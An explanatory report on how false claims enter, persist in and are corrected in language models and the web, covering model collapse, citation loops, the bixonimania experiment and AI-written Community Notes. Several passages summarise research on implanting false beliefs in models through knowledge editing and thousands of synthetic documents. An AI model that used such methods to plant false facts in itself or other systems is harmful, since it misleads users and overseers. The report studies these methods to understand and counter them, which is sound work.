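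Strong associations can override a denial when a model answers a question. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two similar scientists fit a description that ended with a fact ruling one of them out. For example, if the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, the description might say the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". This rules out Einstein, but a model may still pick him because his name and relativity appear together so often in training text. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors occurred even though the model got the relevant facts right when asked about them separately.

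The models in this test read the denial while answering, so the results do not show what the models would have learned from it in training. The wide range of results suggests that some models handle denials well.

The invented facts of O'Neill and colleagues offer a more hopeful hint. Some of the varied training examples contrasted the invented fact with the common belief it contradicted, so they mentioned a claim in order to reject it. The models still learned the invented facts. But these contrasting examples always supplied a replacement for the rejected claim, and they were mixed with others that simply stated the fact. A denial without a replacement might work less well, as it does with people.

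The three models Thelwall tested missed most of the paper retractions they were tested on, although all of them predated the models' training cutoffs. The cause is unclear, but one likely reason is that a retraction notice is a single document, while many other pages describe the paper as valid and later papers that cite it seldom mention the retraction. The models may have been trained on the notices and still learned mostly from the other text.

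### How much web text does AI write?

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million web pages collected by Common Crawl and estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. The overall share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

These figures include old pages. Among newer ones, the share is higher:

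| Source | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and others | Newly published websites | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles since late 2024 | About 50% |

The first two figures come from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, and the third comes from its methodology page. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that these are not a random sample of the web. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports the last estimate, by the firm Graphite, which used a single detector and looked only at articles. Axios also mentions a 2022 Europol report that put the AI share of online content at 90% by 2026, far more than any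 of these studies found.

Pew's estimate of 10% is surprisingly far from the 32.8% reported by Visokay and colleagues, since both teams sampled English pages from the same archive and used the same main detector. Detectors identify statistical patterns in wording, and researchers must decide how strong a pattern must be for a page to count as AI-written. Pew apparently set a stricter cut-off. Its method flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably nearly all by mistake, while the other team's method flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022.

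Visokay and colleagues also corrected their estimate for false alarms and missed AI text. In tests, their main detector caught about 72% of English text known to be entirely AI-written. If Pew's method caught the same share, correcting for both errors would raise its 10% figure to only about 13%. A stricter cut-off misses more, and Visokay and colleagues also excluded very short pages, but these differences may not explain the whole gap. The true share for English pages could lie somewhere between the two figures.

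Detectors do much worse in other languages. The same detector caught only 36% of AI-written text in a non-English test set, and it wrongly flagged 28.5% of older bilingual pages. Much of the test material came from models released around 2023, so the results may not show how well detectors recognise text from newer ones.

AI-written text is not necessarily false, and these studies did not check whether the pages were accurate. Developers who favour well-connected or official sites when collecting training data will gather less AI text. Among the few hundred sites that other important sites link to most, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least connected group. The share was about 6% on both US government and university domains.

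### Repairing a model after training

Training a new model from scratch is the surest way to remove an error from the weights, provided the new training text no longer presents it as true. The developer must first find the false pages, and the usual duplicate and quality filters aren't designed to detect them. Thelwall's results show that a later training cutoff alone is not enough.

Continuing to train an existing model is cheaper than training a new one, but errors don't necessarily fade when the new text leaves them out. Tian and Rizoiu taught a model false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then trained it further on text that didn't mention those countries. After the further training, the model gave a false capital for 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

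Training on the right capitals worked better, at least for direct questions. After this training, models that had learned false capitals in place of the true ones preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. The researchers then used the models in a game where a fixed rule used the model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. The rule picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly less often than chance. It was right 88.4% of the time with models that had received the same later training but had never learned the false capitals.

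The damage was much smaller when the original training text contained the true statements alongside the false ones, which is closer to conditions on the web. In that case, accuracy in the game was 82.7% after the correction. These tests used one small model and three training runs, but they show why a company should test a corrected fact in practical tasks as well as direct questions.

Knowledge editing aims to change a single fact by altering the weights most closely connected with it. It can change answers without much visible damage elsewhere. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports a test with 1,025 incorrect biomedical facts. Altering 1.1% of a model's weights could insert them, while the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. In principle, a company could insert a correction the same way.

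Knowledge editing does less well on harder tests. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in a large open model, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then gave the model related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven. After knowledge editing, the model often picked up one aspect of a claim but failed to apply it consistently.

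The researchers had far more success when they trained the model on 40,000 AI-written documents that supported a false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The model then used most of the false claims in related tasks and defended them when a second model argued against them. The training failed mainly on claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. Training on many consistent documents should also work for a true correction, although the study tested only false claims. Writing thousands of documents might be worthwhile to correct a dangerous medical error, but probably not to correct a minor one, such as a bakery's closing date.

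Corrections can also overwrite one another. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model 20 facts in sequence, then asked it about the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training text for each fact only repeated a statement, and 46% when the text used varied examples. The wording of the later facts mattered most, so a carelessly written new correction could damage several earlier ones.

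Unlearning tries to make a model forget a claim without teaching it a replacement, typically through further training that makes the model less likely to repeat the claim. Its success is hard to verify. Asking a chatbot about a falsehood and getting no false answer is not enough, because a model can stop giving an answer while its weights still hold traces of it. O'Neill and colleagues did not test unlearning, but they found such traces after ordinary forgetting. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned earlier, yet still assigned a plain statement of that fact a higher probability than before it learned the fact. Typically, 69% of the original increase remained, measured on a logarithmic scale.

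## Can an AI-generated falsehood sustain itself?

A falsehood sustains itself if AI systems keep making new copies of it from the old ones. A model generates a false answer, a person or program publishes it, and a later system relies on the published copy and generates the falsehood again. A falsehood can also last without this cycle, since people may keep repeating a rumour that a chatbot started, or a model may produce the same error independently for each user.

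The loop can run at two speeds. In the fast loop, a chatbot or search summary retrieves the false page when someone asks a question. This can happen within minutes of publication and stops once the page disappears or a better one outranks it. In the slow loop, a developer trains a new model on the page, which takes months or years. The new model may then reproduce the falsehood without retrieving anything, even if every page that contained it is gone.

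### A simple growth test

Suppose each false copy leads to b copies in the next cycle, counting itself if it is still online, and corrections then remove a share c of them. In every cycle, the number of copies changes by the factor

b(1 − c)

The falsehood spreads if this factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With the invented numbers b = 1.3 and c = 0.3, the factor is 0.91, and 100 copies fall to about 39 in ten cycles. If corrections remove only 20% of the copies, the factor is 1.04, and 100 copies grow to about 148. The break-even share is 1 − 1/b, or about 23% here, so a modest change in the amount of correction can determine whether the falsehood spreads or dies out.

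The length of a cycle matters as much as the factor. At 4% growth per cycle, the number of copies doubles in about 18 cycles. Doubling therefore takes about four months if a cycle lasts a week, as it might in the fast loop, and about 18 years if a cycle lasts a year, as it might in the slow one.

The formula treats all copies as equal, but a page at the top of the search results may lead to hundreds of new copies while most other pages lead to none. Correcting that page can therefore prevent more new copies than correcting a large share of the others. The formula also keeps b constant, although interest in most topics fades, and it ignores true pages that compete for the same readers.

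It also leaves out fresh errors. Suppose the factor is 0.91, so the falsehood would die out on its own, but a model independently generates it nine more times in each cycle. The number of copies then settles at 9 ÷ (1 − 0.91) = 100, and would eventually fall to zero if the model stopped making the error. A steady or even growing number of copies therefore doesn't prove there is a loop. Nobody has measured b or c for the real cases below.

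### The RGB model of competing answers

*Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) simulates how true and false answers compete when a new topic appears. In its RGB model, each answer is a red, green or blue token with a quality score. Blue (0.5) and green (0.4) are good answers and red (0.1) is a bad one. At the start, people such as reporters and researchers supply equal numbers of each colour.

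The tokens then circulate as people post answers on the web, a search engine indexes them, and curators add some to a language model's training set. The AI system uses both the language model and the search engine to answer users' questions. Users copy some search results and some AI answers back to the web, which creates two loops. Old tokens expire, and those on the web last 100 days on average.

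At each step, an answer of quality q passes the filter with probability

(q + C) ÷ (sum of q + C over all three colours)

C measures how careless the filter is. When C is 0.1, a blue answer passes with probability 0.46 and a red one with probability 0.15, so blue is about three times as likely to pass. When C is 1, the probabilities are 0.375 and 0.275, so blue is only about 1.4 times as likely to pass.

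| Scenario | Search results copied to the web per day | AI answers copied to the web per day | Blue's advantage when users filter AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generative AI | 100 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Present | 100 | 10 | 3 times |
| Future | 10 | 100 | 1.4 times |

The share of copied answers on the web that were bad was about ten times as high in the future scenario as in the other two, and nearly all the bad ones came from the AI system. The present scenario had slightly better results than the one without AI, possibly because the AI system also draws on the training set, which has the strictest filter in the model.

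In both scenarios with AI, 60% to 70% of the language model's information on the topic had already passed through the AI system's own answers. This much recirculation still left few bad answers as long as users checked what they copied. In all three scenarios, the share of bad answers eventually fell to a fairly low level because the filters kept favouring good ones.

The early weeks are riskier because the first few answers that people copy may, by chance, be bad, and the loops then reinforce them. Garetto and colleagues ran 30,000 simulations of the first 120 days and found that an AI system that often declined to answer at first made bad answers much less likely to outnumber good ones, but left more questions unanswered. When the AI system and the search users combined two sources into one answer, the share of bad answers in the future scenario roughly doubled.

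The researchers chose the rates and filter settings themselves, and they warn that the results have no meaning in absolute terms. The scenarios also differ in several settings at once, so comparing them can't show how much of the damage comes from careless users. The model may be too optimistic about plausible falsehoods. An invented quotation looks just like a real one, so even a careful reader may be unable to filter it out. That corresponds to a high C at every step, which none of the scenarios assumes.

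Data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, show how long people can take to recognise a good answer. On its programming site, Stack Overflow, half of the best answers appeared within 77 minutes of the question. But for 10% of questions, users' votes took more than a year to put the best answer first.

### When synthetic text fills the search results

*Spiral of Silence* (2024) ran a loop of this kind with real language models. Over ten rounds, it added model-written text to the collection that a search program used in later rounds. In one version, the first three rounds used successively larger models. Model-written text came to dominate the top five search results, and the share of human text kept falling.

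A model-written page can be accurate, so this measures displacement and not the spread of falsehoods. But displacement can still block corrections. If a chatbot reads only the first five results and all five are model-written pages that share an error, a corrected page in sixth place cannot affect its answer. The search program in these tests used BM25, an old method that ranks documents mainly by the words they share with the question. Commercial search engines also use a site's reputation to rank pages, which should make displacement harder.

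### The dispute about model collapse

Research on the slow loop has focused on model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety when models are trained repeatedly on earlier models' output. Shumailov and others introduced the term in 2023 and published their findings in Nature in 2024, after training each generation of a model on text from the previous one. According to Garetto and colleagues, the models first lost the rare parts of the original data and later produced a narrow range of output that barely resembled it.

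A simpler example shows why the errors build up. Suppose a "model" is just an estimate of an average, based on 1,000 real measurements. It generates 1,000 synthetic measurements scattered around its estimate, and the next model estimates the average from those alone. Each generation adds a new sampling error of the same typical size, so after k generations the expected squared error is k times the original.

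Now suppose each generation keeps all the earlier data, real and synthetic, and adds 1,000 new synthetic measurements. In generation k, the new batch is 1/k of the total, so it shifts the estimate by only 1/k of its sampling error. The squared errors add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generation | Squared error if synthetic data replace the old | Squared error if all data accumulate |
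|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The main reply to the original result comes from *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and others, 2024), which argues that accumulating data avoids collapse rather than merely delaying it, because the error levels off. The paper also reinterprets earlier experiments that had been taken to show that keeping the real data only slowed the decline. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from the limit in the example. It considers accumulation the more realistic assumption, since developers keep their old human text.

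*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. It proves that, for a simplified type of model, synthetic data generally do lasting damage unless their share of the training data shrinks towards zero. When the synthetic data differ substantially from the real data, the damage is greater in larger models.

The two sides partly mean different things by collapse. In the example, accumulation stops the error from growing without limit but leaves it 64% higher than with the real measurements alone. That counts as collapse if the term means a lasting loss, but not if it means endless growth in error. *Position* (2025), a paper about this confusion, points out that under accumulation the error stays bounded even as the share of real data falls towards zero. The comparisons also differ. One test in *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example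 replaces a real one.

Later work suggests that total collapse is avoidable in practice. People keep writing new text, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that newly collected real data prevent collapse if they have enough weight in training. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data completely replace real data, but finds that it is no longer inevitable when even 1% of the data is real. Complete replacement is far from current conditions, since even the higher estimates in the previous section put AI text on a minority of all web pages.

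Most of these studies measure overall error rather than the accuracy of particular facts. An experiment by Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf comes closer to measuring that accuracy. According to Garetto and colleagues, correctness fell in the first generation and rose in later ones, while variety declined, and disappeared altogether when the model was trained only on synthetic data. But the experiment used logical expressions, which a program can check, so it is weak evidence about facts such as a person's birthday. The experiments on false text in the previous section tested particular facts, but covered only one round of training.

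### Why collapse is a different problem from one lasting falsehood

Model collapse erases rare information, which includes most individual falsehoods. A collapsing model might lose an invented quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre along with thousands of true remarks by minor politicians. But a model that shows no sign of collapse and writes varied, fluent text can still repeat one false claim in every generation if its training text contains enough copies of it.

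Model collapse and persistent falsehoods also need different remedies, and a remedy for collapse can make a falsehood more persistent. Keeping all the old data protects a model against collapse, but it also preserves the uncorrected versions of pages that their owners later fixed. Adding human text helps against a falsehood only if that text is correct. The posts about arrested arsonists that misled Tian and Rizoiu's models were ordinary Facebook posts, so filtering out synthetic text would probably not remove them. A particular falsehood may therefore persist even if models avoid collapse.

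### Circular sourcing before and after chatbots

Loops of this kind existed before language models. A reporter can copy an unsourced claim from Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia editor can then cite the newspaper as the source of the claim. The webcomic xkcd named this "citogenesis". In a well-known case that involved only people, a student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, in 2008. Newspapers began to use the name, and the article later cited one of them for it, completing the loop.

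The scholarly equivalent is a nonexistent work that authors keep citing. Tay explains how Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, can make such a work look real. When a reference matches no document in its index, Google Scholar may create an entry marked "[CITATION]" from the reference alone. This is useful for real works that exist only on paper, but an invented work can get an entry the same way and then collect citations like any other. Library catalogues may copy the details and include an option to order the work.

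The nonexistent work that Tay traced to papers dated 2019 and 2021 had 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find it, the chatbot replied that the paper existed and pointed to a journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the work as fake, when its search found a post by the supposed authors saying so, but the results varied with the prompt.

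This shows one half of the fast loop, in which a chatbot retrieves a false copy and states the falsehood again. There is no evidence of the other half, in which someone cites the work after a chatbot has confirmed it. If the dates on the earliest papers are right, a person rather than AI probably made the original mistake, but Tay doubts the dates because the journals are of poor quality.

Zhao and colleagues found that references to works that exist only as citations in Google Scholar have increased steeply since 2024 in all four collections they audited. Some authors are probably copying invented references from each other's papers. But a model may also give the same invented reference to several people who ask similar questions, which would add copies without any loop, and the count alone can't show how much of the increase comes from each.

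Repetition also makes falsehoods harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues counted a title as real if several papers consistently cited it, so their audit is least able to detect the fake titles that have spread most.

Errors unrelated to AI show more clearly how readily authors copy references. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million citations in papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. The error repeated most often, a wrong title for a real paper on image recognition, appeared in 16 papers. It probably came from OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, whose "cite" button returned the wrong title. *GhostCite* also traced one error from a prominent paper to later papers that copied it. In its survey, 39 of 94 researchers admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them.

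The slow loop for references is still conjecture. Zhao and colleagues argue that future models will learn today's invented references, because developers train on the open-access papers that contain them. Tay doubts that this explains the references models invent now, since each false one makes up a tiny fraction of the training text. However, the experiments in the previous section suggest that a small fraction can matter when no other text contradicts it, and hardly anyone publishes a page saying that a work does not exist. Tay proposes testing the idea directly by checking whether models unusually often cite nonexistent works that were already cited before ChatGPT.

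### An invented disease called bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted a false claim to see how far it would spread. In the spring of 2024 she published blog posts and two preprints about bixonimania, a made-up condition in which blue light from screens darkens the skin around the eyes. She left many clues that the condition was fake, as she recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the methods section described the paper as made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

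Chatbots soon repeated the claim. In April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of these answers followed questions that named the disease, and others followed descriptions of symptoms, though Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that a chatbot would suggest bixonimania only after ruling out more common conditions such as allergies.

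She designed the test partly to show her students how text from Common Crawl gets into models. But the first blog post appeared only in mid-March, which left at most about six weeks for a crawl, training and the release of a new model. The early answers therefore probably came from live search, which makes them evidence for the fast loop. Later answers could have come from either live search or training data.

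The claim then reached a medical journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, a real complaint. One sentence calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the complaint linked to blue light and cites one of the fake preprints. Banchhor and colleagues may have found the preprint through a chatbot or an ordinary search, and they probably did not read far into it.

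| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | First blog post |
| April 2024 | First preprint; chatbots describe the disease as real |
| May 6, 2024 | Second preprint |
| November 27, 2024 | Journal article cites the second preprint |
| March 30, 2026 | Journal retracts the article |
| April 7, 2026 | Nature reports on the experiment |
| April 10, 2026 | Preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

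The journal took 16 months to issue its correction. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), credited to the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, stayed up for 23 months. The server withdrew it three days after *Nature*'s report.

The claim could have sustained itself only if the journal article made chatbots repeat it more often or more confidently. Osmanovic Thunström believes that it did, because a peer-reviewed source now mentioned the disease. But she doesn't compare chatbots' answers before and after the article appeared, and they had already been describing the disease as real seven months earlier. It is also unclear whether AI helped get the claim into the journal. The case shows that chatbots can repeat a planted claim and that a journal can publish it, but not that either caused the other.

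A person planted this claim deliberately, so the loop did not start with a model's mistake. The case in which Grok misidentified the Bondi Beach hero may be the closest to a complete fast loop, since the original article seemed to be AI-generated and Grok published the false name in its own replies. But nobody has shown that Grok's later answers relied on its earlier ones rather than on the article.

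### What can break the loop

The best argument against self-sustaining falsehoods is that people have a chance to stop them at each step. After Nature's report, several chatbots began to describe bixonimania correctly, because news coverage had created prominent pages calling the disease fake that any system with live search could find. On a smaller scale, ChatGPT found the post denying that the 43-times-cited paper existed. Live search can therefore correct a falsehood as well as spread it, depending on whether someone has published a rebuttal and whether the search finds it.

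Better ranking of sources lowers b, the number of new copies that each old one produces. Tay points out that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, unlike Google Scholar, do not create entries for references they can't match to a known work. Research tools that search only these databases are therefore much less likely to present an invented work as real. But a loose matching program may still link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title and wrongly credit that paper with a citation.

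Software can also prevent a model from writing references at all. In a design Tay describes, every passage in the database has a code, and the model cites passages only by their codes. An ordinary program then checks that each code belongs to a passage the search returned and replaces it with the full reference from the database. The model never writes an author's name or a title, so it cannot invent one, but it can still misdescribe what the work says. The method also requires a fixed, curated collection, so it is hard to apply to the open web.

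Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely invent citations. If most of today's fake citations are newly invented rather than copied, this improvement could do more than any correction. But Maxim Topaz, whose team audited medical papers, told Retraction Watch that the contamination already in print "does not go away when the AI gets better". Even a model that never invents citations can retrieve an old fake one and cite it.

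Fact-checkers and other critics raise c, the share of copies that corrections remove, but they tend to choose claims that many people have seen or that can do obvious harm. A falsehood about a prime minister or a disease is likely to attract someone with a reason to rebut it, while an invented reference in the middle of a long list usually isn't. Copies of that reference also don't expire as copies do in the RGB model, because journals keep papers online indefinitely.

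Publishers had acted on only 1.6% of the papers in which Topaz's team found fabricated references. If corrections removed 1.6% of a falsehood's copies each cycle and the rest stayed online, the number of copies would grow if every 60 or so led to one new copy per cycle. Even with no new copies, more than four-fifths would remain after ten cycles.

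## What makes corrections faster or carries them further?

On X, most of the delay comes before anyone writes a note, so one way to speed up corrections is to have programs draft notes soon after doubtful posts appear. X has allowed such programs since September 2025. Developers connect them through a public API, and human contributors rate their notes as they would any others.

### AI note writers

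The R Street Institute examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. The 24 active AI accounts wrote 7.4% of them.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share rated helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Share of political notes displayed | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Share of notes on war and conflict displayed | 13.2% | 7.1% |
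| Median time from note to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used for each note displayed | 304 | 908 |

The rating stage was not clearly faster for AI notes, since the 0.3-hour difference could be due to chance. R Street measured time from when a note was submitted, so its study can't show whether AI writers submitted theirs sooner. It matters more that AI notes needed fewer ratings, because volunteers don't have time to rate every note.

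AI writers were weakest at judging whether a post needed a note. Raters said no note was needed in 50.6% of their unhelpful ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

Part of the AI writers' lead probably comes from their choice of posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, the reverse of R Street's result. When a post had both kinds, the human note usually came first, because X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. The human notes therefore collected more ratings (a median of 51, against 22), and X's formula keeps the scores of notes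 with few ratings low.

To allow for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 to 0.18. In a separate analysis of individual ratings, the AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

X has since given AI writers earlier access to posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as of June 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues are on X's Community Notes team, so they have an interest in its success. AI writers with a good record can now use a feed of about 24,000 posts a day. A post can enter the feed after a single user asks Grok whether it is true. Half the posts are no more than about three hours old when they enter, and a tenth are at most nine minutes old. X's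 own AI writer, which uses Grok models, wrote 52% of the notes displayed that month. When it and another writer both proposed a note on a post, its note came first 60% of the time.

Miller and colleagues do not report the full time from post to visible note, but a rough calculation shows how much an early draft could help. Suppose a draft appears after three hours and the ratings take six more. Given the half-life of 6.25 hours and the 61.2% reduction in later reposts that Chuai and colleagues measured, a note visible after nine hours would prevent about 23% of a post's reposts, compared with about 8% at the older median lag of 18.1 hours.

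AI writers may also reduce the number of false posts that never get a note. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42% of posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors were satisfied with the AI note. But some contributors might have written a note if the AI writer had not come first, so the 42% may not all be extra corrections.

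The growth has concentrated much of the work in a few accounts. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. If one of them stops working or consistently misses some kinds of falsehood, many posts could go uncorrected.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, draws political conclusions from its data. It opposes European-style rules on content moderation and wants federal law to override state rules on AI used for fact-checking. It would also keep Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The study compares AI writers with human volunteers on X but does not compare X with a regulated system, so it supports the use of AI notes much better than it supports these policies.

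### When the automated corrector is wrong

In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz relied on the note in a since-deleted post. The AI writer later acknowledged its mistake. In other cases the ratings stopped errors, including one in a note stating that Donald Trump's presidency ended in January 2021.

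X now screens AI writers before contributors rate their notes. A new writer must pass checks on its latest 50 notes, and at least 95% of them need working links. After that, its daily quota depends on how raters judge its notes, and can rise from 50 to 500 if its success rate doubles from 10% to 20%. X's own AI writer has more filters. One compares screenshots of a post with screenshots of the note's sources, and rejects a claim that a video is old unless a source contains the same video. A filter like this might have caught the error about the Boston protest. Most of the other filters predict whether raters will like a note, which tests its accuracy only indirectly.

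Raters can misjudge notes too. Wu and colleagues took 634 health notes that raters had found helpful and checked whether the sources were relevant, whether the note represented them correctly and whether it helped the reader. Only 73% passed all three checks. One note rebutted a claim about COVID-19 vaccines by citing a page that did not mention vaccines. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. However, their checks also relied on AI models, which may have wrongly rejected some sound notes.

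CrowdNotes+, a proposed remedy, uses a language model to write notes and applies the same three checks in order, so a well-written note with irrelevant sources fails the first check. In one version, a person supplies the sources and the model writes the note. In the other, the model also searches for sources and picks the most useful ones. The test covered 15 models and 1,268 health notes, half of which raters had judged unhelpful.

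| Writer | Sources chosen by | Notes that passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 39.4% |
| OpenAI's o3 | People | 63.8% |
| OpenAI's o3 | The model | 81.2% |
| Ministral-8B, a small open model | The model | 36.0% |

The human figure is low partly because the sample contained so many rejected notes. Among notes that raters had found helpful, the gap was smaller, at 73% for people and 92% for o3 with its own sources. Three annotators compared 100 pairs of notes and preferred o3's in 87% of comparisons. But the test took place outside X and did not measure how much time the system would save. Wu and colleagues recommend that a person verify the evidence for health corrections rather than leaving them to a model alone.

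Human checking slows corrections. In the calculation above, a note displayed as soon as the AI writer had drafted it, three hours after the post, would prevent about 44% of reposts instead of 23%. But X would then have displayed every AI note in R Street's data, including the 82% that raters had not approved. Most of those never received a verdict, so nobody knows how many were wrong.

The R Street Institute suggests showing raters notes by writers with a good record first. It estimates that 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would be displayed if they got enough ratings. This is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the neglected notes are as good as those raters chose to judge. R Street also suggests adding AI raters, whose votes would count for less than human votes. AI raters could shorten the wait, but if similar models write and rate the notes, they may make the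 same mistakes.

### Checks before publication

A check before publication can prevent the error, and software can do much of the checking for references. The simplest method looks up each title in a database and asks the author to confirm any that are missing. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, 4.9% of references had no match at the first attempt. At that rate, an author citing 50 works would have to confirm two or three, most of which would be real works that the database lacks.

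A more sensitive checker can create far more work. The most sensitive one that Badalova and Mayr tested flagged about half of the sound references. If three of 1,000 references were invented, which is close to the rate in PubMed Central, that checker would probably flag all three, along with about 500 sound references. A journal could use it to decide what a person should check, but could not fairly reject papers based on its results.

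Newsrooms can apply a similar test to quotations by requiring the writer to record where each one came from and a colleague to find the exact words there. General rules on AI did not prevent the errors at Berlingske, and an ordinary review did not catch the disputed sentence at the Sacramento Bee. At Ars Technica, searching Scott Shambaugh's blog post for the quoted words would have exposed the error in seconds. Checking the Poilievre quotation would have taken longer because it required listening to a speech.

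Before publication, the writer only has to produce one source, which is much easier than proving later that a quotation does not exist. These cases suggest that the rule would work, but they do not show how many errors it would prevent. The rule would also add work to every article, including the many that contain no false quotations.

### Retraction notices that software can read

A reader can see from a watermark that a journal has retracted a paper, but a search tool may extract only the text and lose the warning. The tool needs retraction data it can check. Since 2023 Crossref, which registers DOIs for scholarly publishers, has made Retraction Watch's list of retractions freely available. An AI research tool can look up each retrieved paper's DOI in that list, then leave out retracted papers or label them before the model reads them.

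This could shorten the delay from years to days for the tools that relied on retracted papers in *MIT Technology Review*'s test. Developers could also use the list to label retracted papers in training text. The models that Thelwall tested seem to have learned little from separate retraction notices, so a label on the paper itself might help more.

The method depends on publishers reporting retractions promptly, and it fails for copies without a DOI. It also does nothing about errors that no journal has acted on, such as most of the invented references that Topaz's team found. A yes-or-no label would be too crude for many of those papers. If one reference is invented but the experiment is sound, the data should identify the reference so software can ignore it and still use the results.

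### Telling people who received a false answer

A company that corrects a chatbot's answer could also notify the people who received the old one. Social media companies have tried something similar. Facebook announced in April 2020 that it would show messages to people who had liked, reacted to or commented on harmful false posts about COVID-19 that it later removed. In February 2023, X announced that it would alert users when a note appeared on a post they had liked, replied to or reposted. Both methods miss people who only read the post, whereas a chatbot company could notify every signed-in user who received the answer.

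Errors from retrieved pages are the easiest to trace. If the company records which pages were behind each answer, it can find every answer that used a page later shown to be false without reading the conversations. Some of those answers may have used a different part of the page. An error from the model's weights leaves no such record, so the company would have to search the conversations and would find more false matches.

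Suppose 1,000 people received a false answer, 60% of them were signed in, and half of those opened a correction notice. The correction would reach 300 people, or 30%. In the earlier example, only 4% happened to ask again and saw the right answer. Both sets of figures are invented, but they illustrate why a notice could reach many more people than a repaired answer alone.

Car recalls offer a model for deciding when to send a correction notice. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must write to registered owners within 60 days of reporting it to the regulator, but manufacturers don't send letters about misprints in the manual. A chatbot company could also notify users only of serious errors, though it would need to send a notice about a wrong voting deadline much sooner than 60 days. A second notice might be worthwhile for lasting medical errors, since accuracy reminders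 help people retain a correction.

A correction notice can itself harm privacy. An email about a wrong answer on HIV treatment could reveal a diagnosis to anyone who shares the inbox, so a message inside the original conversation would be safer. But that message could not reach people who used the chatbot without an account or had deleted the conversation. Keeping every conversation in case it needs correcting would solve that problem, but it would harm privacy too much.

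### Legal duties to correct

European data protection law already comes close to requiring such notices. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have errors in their personal data corrected. A company must respond within one month, but can extend this by two months for complex requests. Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It is unclear whether a chatbot's earlier users count as recipients. If they do, a company with records of who received the false answer would find it harder to argue that notifying them is impossible.

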